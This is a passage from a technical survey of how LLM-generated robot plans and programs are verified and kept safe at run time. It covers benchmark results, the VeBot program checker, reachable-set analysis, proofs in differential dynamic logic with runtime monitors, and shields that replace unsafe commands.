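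| Model | Formulas with the right meaning | Safe plans | Safe trajectories | Trajectories both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 73.9% | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

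All six models did much worse at the third level, but that level used a different simulator and different tasks, and added physical rules such as minimum distances. The table therefore doesn't show how many safe plans turned into unsafe trajectories.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best formulas and the safest plans, yet only about a third of its trajectories were safe. GPT-5.5 ranked fourth of the six models on both formulas and plans, and first on safe trajectories. Six models are weak evidence, but the rankings suggest that a high score for safe plans is a poor predictor of safe execution.

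Trajectories were safe much less often in long tasks than in short ones. Claude Sonnet 4's trajectories were safe in 43.1% of short tasks and 5.7% of long ones, although 91.2% of its plans for long tasks in the other simulator were safe. GPT-5's trajectories were safe in 86.4% of short tasks and 10.3% of long ones. The robot has more chances to break a rule in a longer task, and one violation makes the whole trajectory unsafe.

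### Verified plans on physical robots

In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran verified plans on a physical robot, though it was a desktop arm rather than a mobile robot. A language model planned how to stack blocks under safety rules, and a formal verifier checked the plans. The verifier accepted a plan in 36 of 60 planning trials. The arm completed 27 of those 36 plans and failed on the other nine, either because it placed a block too imprecisely or because the stack was too high for it to reach.

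The success rate was 75%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 86%. A limit on stack height would be easy to add to the formal model. Imprecise placement would be harder to include, because the model describes position no more finely than "on top of". The experiment measured whether the arm finished its task, not how often it did harm, and the failure that Xu and colleagues show broke none of the encoded rules. They also did not measure perception errors, although a vision-language model wrote each formal problem from photographs.

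Zhan and colleagues ran two plans on a real robot arm that had to heat corn in a microwave that had a metal can inside. The plan that failed the check in simulation broke the same rule on the real arm by leaving the can in. They say the matching result reflects the description of actions that the simulation and the real arm share, and does not test how well simulation predicts reality.

Programs that have not been formally verified can vary widely in how well they transfer to hardware. Li and colleagues cite a system whose programs solved 10 tasks in simulation and 8 of those on the robot. They also cite a robotic endoscopy study in which a combination of controllers looked sound when researchers replayed recorded data, but all 16 insertion attempts on the physical robot failed and ended in an emergency stop.

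The evidence is thinner for mobile robots. Yang and colleagues (2024) show single runs of the Jackal. VASO's 97.2% compliance is the share of rules that plans satisfied in the model checker. The paper measures task completion in simulation and includes physical runs only as illustrations. None of these studies counts how often verified programs break their rules on a physical mobile robot. A useful count would need many encounters. A hundred without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of 3%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 without a violation.

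## Carrying a guarantee over to the physical robot

Four methods narrow the gap between the verified model and the physical robot. While the robot runs, each method measures or enforces something that the verification had to assume. None removes every assumption, and most depend on the robot being able to stop safely when a runtime check fails.

### Checking the program in pieces

A check done before the robot sets out relies on an earlier map. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead check the program one piece at a time, each against the latest map, in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*. Their system, VeBot, controls a wheeled household robot with an arm.

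The language model writes in a small robot language, not Python. `goto 1,4,90;` sends the robot to a point with a given heading, `forward 3;` drives it three metres, and `if` and `while` work as in Python. A compiler rejects misspelt commands, undefined variables and commands in the wrong order, such as `goto` before the robot has started to build its map. It lists all the errors at once, with line numbers, and the language model corrects them. The compiler then turns the program into a control flow graph, a diagram in which arrows connect each block of commands to the blocks that can follow it.

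VeBot goes through this graph from the start and compares each command with the current map and the robot's position. `forward 3` needs three metres of free space, `goto` needs a reachable destination, and `grasp` needs an object within the arm's reach. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the precondition holds, VeBot approves the command and updates the robot's predicted position.
- If the command would cause a collision, VeBot sends the reason to the language model, which rewrites the rest of the program.
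- If the command leads into an area the robot has not scanned, nobody can tell yet whether it is safe. VeBot replaces it with a drive to the nearest reachable point on the known map. The robot scans from there, and the check resumes.
- If the next branch depends on something unknown, such as whether the remote control is on the table, the robot first carries out the approved commands and finds out.

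The guarantee for each piece assumes that the map stays correct while the robot carries it out. At half a metre per second, `forward 3` takes six seconds, and someone can step in front of the robot in that time. Nie and colleagues motivate VeBot partly with moving obstacles, but they treat re-checking after unexpected changes as future work. The map can also be incomplete. A flat laser scanner measures one horizontal slice of the room, so the map may lack a table top above that slice unless the camera adds it.

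They tested VeBot on 35 simulated tasks, including fetching objects, finding places and interpreting vague requests such as "I am thirsty". They compared it with Code as Policies, with a version of Code as Policies that returns Python's error messages to the language model, and with ProgPrompt, in which the language model adds its own run-time checks to the code. VeBot succeeded on at least 31 of the 35 tasks with each of five language models. No other method succeeded on more than 20. They then ran 15 tasks on a physical robot in a single room:

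| Language model | Code as Policies | With error messages | ProgPrompt | VeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Qwen-14B | 4 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen-32B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

The gap is large, but it does not prove that the programs were safe. A task counted as a success if the program ran without program errors or runtime failures, so a robot that passed two centimetres from a child's hand would still succeed. As worded, the definition also accepts a program that does the wrong thing without an error. The comparison with plain Code as Policies is also uneven, because that method had one attempt per task and the others had up to five rounds of correction. VeBot differs from the other methods in its language, its error messages and its map checks, and the researchers did not test these separately. Some of the gain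 probably comes from the small language alone, because it gives the language model fewer ways to make mistakes.

When a program is checked in pieces rather than as a whole, the robot has already carried out the earlier pieces by the time a later one fails the check. In the paper's example, the robot drives to a table and picks up the remote control before VeBot finds that the next destination is blocked. That does no harm, because the language model can choose another destination. It would matter more if the robot had already poured a drink or locked a door.

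One answer is to collect the missing information first. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes NESYRO, which scores each skill call before the robot runs the program. A planner checks whether the call is possible given what the robot has observed, and a language model estimates how plausible it is. If the score is too low, NESYRO writes a short probing program, for example to test whether a drawer is locked, and checks that program in the same way. On a physical robot arm that started without some of the facts it needed, NESYRO completed 57.5% of tasks, compared with 10.6% for Code as Policies. The number of irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7.

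Nothing guarantees that a probe is harmless, because the result was seven rather than zero and a language model estimates half of the score. Even when the arm started with all the relevant facts, it completed only 68.8% of tasks, partly because it often failed to press a light switch accurately enough.

### Every position the robot could reach

VeBot predicts one position for the robot after each command. A more cautious approach is to compute a reachable set, which contains every position and speed the robot could have at a given time. If the sets for all the steps of a plan stay clear of obstacles, the robot can't collide as long as the assumptions behind the sets hold.

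Engineers often compute reachable sets from equations of motion. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, compute them from recorded data, because the equations may not fit the real robot. The calculation works as follows:

1. Drive the robot in an empty space and record 600 steps, each with the robot's state, the command and the state that followed.
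2. For the next planned command, fit a linear formula to the recordings that predicts the next state.
3. Find the largest error the formula makes on the recordings. Add an allowance for noise in the recordings and another for states and commands that lie between the recorded ones.
4. Apply the formula to every point of the current set, and widen the result by these allowances and by the noise of the new step.
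5. Repeat for each planned command, and test whether any of the sets overlaps an obstacle.

In symbols, the update is

R_next = M(R, u) + W + E + G.

R is the current set, u is the command, and M is the fitted formula. W is the noise bound, E is the formula's possible error, and G is the allowance for gaps in the data. Adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other. The researchers use zonotopes, shapes with parallel opposite sides, because a computer can add them very quickly.

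Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall. Its position is 1.00 m, give or take 2 cm. The plan has three commands, each 0.5 m/s for 0.2 seconds, so the formula adds 10 cm per step. The noise bound is 1 cm. The formula differed from the recordings by up to 1 cm, and the recordings were noisy by up to 1 cm, so its true error could be 2 cm. Gaps in the data add another 1 cm. Each step therefore widens the set of possible positions by 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 cm on either side.

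| Step | Expected position | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 0.98 to 1.02 m |
| 1 | 1.10 m | 1.04 to 1.16 m |
| 2 | 1.20 m | 1.10 to 1.30 m |
| 3 | 1.30 m | 1.16 to 1.44 m |

If the wall is at 1.40 m, the robot is expected to stop 10 cm short of it, but the last set extends 4 cm past the wall, so the plan fails. At 0.4 m/s, the last set would end at 1.38 m and the plan would pass. Hafez and colleagues' software automatically makes this kind of correction by changing the commands to move the sets away from the obstacle.

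If the system can't find a safe correction in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan. Every approved plan ends with the robot at a standstill, which makes the safety proof short. The robot starts at rest in a safe place, and at each later step it either gets a new plan that has passed the check or finishes the old one and stops. If the assumptions hold, a bad plan from the language model can therefore waste time but can't cause a collision.

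The sets grow with every step, and in the example the set would be about four metres wide after 50 steps. The software therefore checks only three to five commands at a time and repeats the check as the robot moves. This makes the method also suit language models that issue commands while the robot is running. For a finished program, an engineer could put the same check inside the `drive()` skill.

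Hafez and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in two simulated environments, and report no collisions. Checking a three-step plan with three obstacles took 0.04 seconds, and a ten-step plan with five obstacles took 0.22 seconds. The robot could pass within 10 cm of obstacles. A simpler filter that looked only one step ahead needed 50 cm of clearance and still allowed some collisions. In the hardware test, a small car called a JetRacer drove around boxes to a goal. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position, so this didn't test the car's own sensors. The researchers also don't report how often the car's measured position fell inside the predicted set, which would test the method most directly.

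The proof assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot detects all of them instantly. The simulated TurtleBot's laser readings were 5 degrees apart, which is about 17 cm at a distance of two metres, so a chair leg could fit between two of them.

The noise bound is harder to justify because it has to hold wherever the robot works, while the recordings come from an empty test area. Hafez and colleagues assume that the robot moves the same way wherever it is, so the data have to cover only its heading, speed and turning rate. If 600 recordings are spread evenly over combinations of these three, they include about eight values of each. If the test floor was dry, the recordings don't show how the robot moves on a wet one. Recording more data on more kinds of floor would help, but if this widens the bound, the robot will keep further from obstacles.

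The robot can also test the bound as it drives. If it measures its position as 1.18 m after the first step in the example, that position is outside the set, so at least one assumption is wrong and the robot should brake. Hafez and colleagues don't include such a test, but it is the main idea behind a method that starts from a proof.

### Proofs about continuous motion

A proof in differential dynamic logic can cover any number of steps and any speeds and delays that meet the proof's conditions, whereas a reachable set covers only a few steps with specific numerical values. The logic describes a robot as a hybrid program, in which discrete decisions alternate with continuous motion governed by differential equations.

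Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use a robot in a corridor as their example. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle, V the robot's top speed and T the longest time between two decisions. At each decision the controller has two options:

- Drive, at any speed from 0 to V. It may do this only if d ≥ T × V.
- Stop. This is always allowed.

The distance then shrinks at the chosen speed for at most T seconds, until the next decision. The safety claim, for any T and V that are not negative, is

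d ≥ 0 → [(decide; move)*] d ≥ 0.

The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that a robot that has not yet reached the obstacle never drives through it.

The proof uses d ≥ 0 as an invariant, as in deductive verification of a loop. If the robot stops, d doesn't change. If it drives, it covers at most T × V before the next decision, and it started with at least that much room. Either way, d ≥ 0 still holds after one round, and so after any number of rounds. KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic, checks each step.

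With V = 0.5 m/s and T = 0.2 s, the robot may drive whenever it has at least 10 cm of free space. This model assumes the robot can stop instantly, which Bohrer and colleagues justify by their robot's low speed relative to its braking power. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s also needs room to brake, and the model in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* includes this braking distance.

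The proof doesn't depend on how the controller picks a speed within the limits, so an unverified program written by a language model can pick it, as long as something checks that each choice meets the conditions.

### Checking that the proof still applies

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, stress that a proof about a model covers the real system only while the system fits the model, and that otherwise "all bets are off". Their method derives from the proved model the conditions that software should test at run time, and proves that these conditions are the right ones. The corridor robot gets two tests:

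- Before each command, the controller monitor tests whether the proof allows it. The new speed must be zero, or it must be between 0 and V with d ≥ T × V. If the command fails the test, the robot stops.
- After each command, the plant monitor tests whether the robot moved as the model predicts ("plant" is the engineering term for the physical system). If the robot was 2.00 m from the wall, it should be at least 1.90 m away 0.2 seconds later. A reading of 1.86 m means that the robot is too fast, that the obstacle is moving towards it or that the sensor is wrong. The robot stops in this case too.

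These tests still have to run on a computer, which rounds numbers and may have a faulty compiler. VeriPhy turns the tests into machine code with a proof for each stage. It handles rounding by storing each number as a range. If the robot needs 10 cm and the range for the distance is 9.99 to 10.01 cm, the test is inconclusive, so the robot stops. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the result as a sandbox for the controller.

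The sandbox works only if the untrusted program can't overwrite the memory that the monitors use, and Bohrer and colleagues list this among their assumptions. This assumption may not hold when the program comes from a coding agent with full access to the robot's computer. Running the monitors on a separate computer would be safer.

The plant monitor can also react too late. Suppose the corridor robot is 12 cm from a wall and needs 10 cm of clearance to drive, so it drives. If it is moving at 0.7 m/s on a ramp, it covers 14 cm in the next 0.2 seconds and hits the wall before the next test. If the engineer knows that the robot never exceeds 0.7 m/s on any ramp in the building, they can set V to 0.7 m/s. The robot then needs 14 cm of clearance, so it stops. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no fallback can be proved safe without some limit of this kind.

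Both monitors also miss errors that produce normal-looking readings. If the sensors fail to detect a person standing in the corridor, the distance readings still fit the model and the robot keeps driving.

Bohrer and colleagues ran their code on a commercial robot, but only at low speed in a straight line. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* used the same tools for a simulated car on three tracks. With the most reliable automatic controller, at most 1% of commands failed the test for commands. The car's motion failed a separate test 4% of the time on tight, slow turns, 8% on faster medium turns and 66% on wide curves at almost 30 m/s.

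The paper's conclusion that the guarantees hold most of the time is true of two of the three tracks. On the third, the guarantee is absent two thirds of the time, so it isn't worth much there. Delivery robots drive more like the test robot did in the slow turns, where the fit was best. An engineer can also allow a larger deviation from the planned path, but this weakens the guarantee.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measures this trade-off on Autoware, an open-source driving system that developers also use on real roads. Ishii adapted the model from the waypoint study, proved it again in the current version of KeYmaera X, and ran Autoware on 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. He divided the recordings into short stretches, each ending when the car reaches or passes a chosen waypoint. For a speed tolerance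 of 0.8 m/s, the table shows the share of stretches in which the car met every condition of the proof and reached the waypoint.

| Position tolerance | Simple simulator | Simulator with detailed physics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 63.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.2 m | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| 0.8 m | 84.9% | 80.7% |

A tolerance of 20 cm gives most of the benefit, and raising it to 80 cm adds little. The fit is worse in the more realistic simulator, which suggests that it would be worse still on a real car. These figures also leave out 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the more realistic one that produced no recordings because planning or control failed.

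The car reached its waypoint in every stretch that met all the conditions. The proof guarantees only that some series of allowed commands leads to the waypoint, so Autoware's controller must also have chosen commands that did.

Ishii analysed the recordings afterwards, so the monitor never stopped a car. His proof also covers only how closely the car follows its path. If the planning software puts a waypoint behind a parked lorry, a car that follows the path perfectly will hit the lorry. Anyone who uses such a proof has to check separately that the waypoints are safe.

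### Replacing unsafe commands

When a runtime monitor such as SafeGate's finds a violation, it halts the robot. A shield instead replaces the unsafe command with a safe one, and the robot carries on. The delivery robot's shield needs only one bit of memory, which records whether a person was ahead at the previous step. If a person was ahead and the program issues a drive command, the shield sends `stop()` instead. With this shield, even the faulty delivery loop obeys its rule, because the robot waits until the person has left.

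Other rules require the shield to look ahead. Suppose a robot has speed levels from 0 to 15, can slow down by at most 5 levels per step, and must not exceed level 3 on a slippery floor. The floor may become slippery at any step. The robot can slow to level 3 by the next step only if it is at level 8 or below, so the shield has to limit the speed to 8 on dry floors, although no rule states that limit. A monitor that checked only the current step would allow level 12 on a dry floor and detect the problem too late for the robot to obey the rule.

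Software can compute such limits before the robot runs by treating the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The surroundings determine the sensor readings, the robot chooses a command, and the robot loses if it ever breaks a rule. The software finds every situation from which the robot can avoid losing whatever the surroundings do, and the shield then allows only commands that keep the robot in those situations.

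*SafeTap*, a 2026 conference paper by Rodríguez and Sánchez, describes a shield of this kind for a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a request such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode the gait, speed, turn and posture. Another 20 bits describe conditions such as the terrain, slope and battery level. The researchers write rules in terms of whole numbers rather than individual bits, such as "speed at most 3 on slippery terrain". Other rules forbid galloping on steep slopes and jumping when the battery is low.

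They simulated four versions of the robot in 120 scenarios each. A scenario lasted 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, and the terrain, slope and obstacles changed at random.

| Source of the requests | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language model | 560 | 0 |
| A language model that receives explanations of the shield's corrections | 356 | 0 |

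Without the shield, the robot broke a rule about once per scenario. The explanations cut repeated unsafe requests by 59% in longer runs, but they didn't come close to replacing the shield. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond step. The paper also reports that the translation by Claude took less than 4 milliseconds per step. A call to a large language model takes far longer than that, so the simulation presumably didn't make a new call at every step.

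The zeros show that the software works as designed, but they are weaker evidence about a physical robot, because the shield and the simulation share the same simplified description of the world. For example, none of the rules in the paper limits how fast the robot can slow down. When the terrain becomes slippery, the shield may cut the speed from 12 to 3 within one 20-millisecond step, and the simulation counts the rule as obeyed. A real robot with a heavy load can't slow down that fast. Rodríguez and Sánchez call the work a first step towards deployment and say that tests on a physical robot are under way. Adding a braking limit to the game, as in the example with speed level 8, would make the shield more realistic.

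Shields can also make robots slower. In a separate test with odd requests, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield intervened about 7% of the time, and the average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. The researchers don't report how often the shielded robot did what it was asked.

### What a shield makes unnecessary

If a shield enforces a rule, nobody has to prove that each program obeys it. The rule no longer depends on translating the program accurately into an automaton, so a translator that skips an error handler can't cause a false pass for that rule. Programs that were verified individually but are unsafe when run in sequence are also less of a problem, because the shield keeps its memory from one program to the next. Once the robot has visited the isolation ward, the shield will block a trip to the kitchen, whichever program commands it. A shield also works when a coding agent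 issues single commands.

But a shield can enforce only what it can observe and control. If it handles only the program's commands, it can't keep the navigation software from choosing a route through the ward. To prevent that, it would have to sit between the navigation software and the wheels and have an accurate map. A shield also needs a correct specification and working sensors, as a model checker does.

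Checking the program before it runs is still worthwhile, because the program isn't notified when the shield replaces a command and continues to the next line. Suppose the shield blocks `go_to("kitchen")` and the next lines are `pick_up("meal")` and `go_to("room 12")`. The robot may try to pick up a meal in an empty corridor and then arrive at room 12 without one. A check before the trip would have found the conflict while there was still time to schedule a disinfection.

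The shield's guarantee also depends on assumptions about the surroundings. *SafeTap*, for example, assumes that the slope reading changes by at most 2 levels per step. A robot that steps off a kerb could break this assumption, and the shield might then have no safe command left.

### A safe state to fall back to

Hafez and colleagues' robot brakes when it has no new safe plan, and the corridor robot stops when a monitor detects a problem. Both proofs assume that a stopped robot is safe. That is usually true for a robot in a corridor, but not for a drone with an empty battery or a legged robot on a steep, icy slope.

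The fallback also has to work when the robot needs it. A motor controller may acknowledge a stop command while the robot keeps rolling, so the monitor should check the measured speed as well as the command. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to whole tasks. Its system treats the result of a command as unresolved until a sensor confirms it, and doesn't repeat a command just because confirmation is missing. For example, a robot that may already have put an object into a cabinet should look before it tries again. In simulation, the system completed all 14 test cases meant to be completable, without issuing a forbidden command. Repeating `stop()` does no harm, so a robot that is still moving can send it again. After a few failures, though, it needs another way to stop, such as a brake that engages when the power is cut.

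Sometimes no safe command exists. Suppose a hospital has two rules for its delivery robot: never stand still in a lift doorway, and never move while a person is within half a metre. If someone steps up to the robot while it is in the doorway, it breaks one rule by stopping and the other by moving. A shield can't prevent this by keeping the robot out of the doorway whenever someone is nearby, since a person can arrive a moment after it enters. It can enforce both rules only by never letting the robot use the lift.

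Software that computes shields finds this conflict before the robot runs, because the robot loses the game from every doorway. The hospital then has to decide which rule matters more. It could let the robot leave the doorway at 0.1 m/s with a person nearby, or let the robot block the lift until the person moves.
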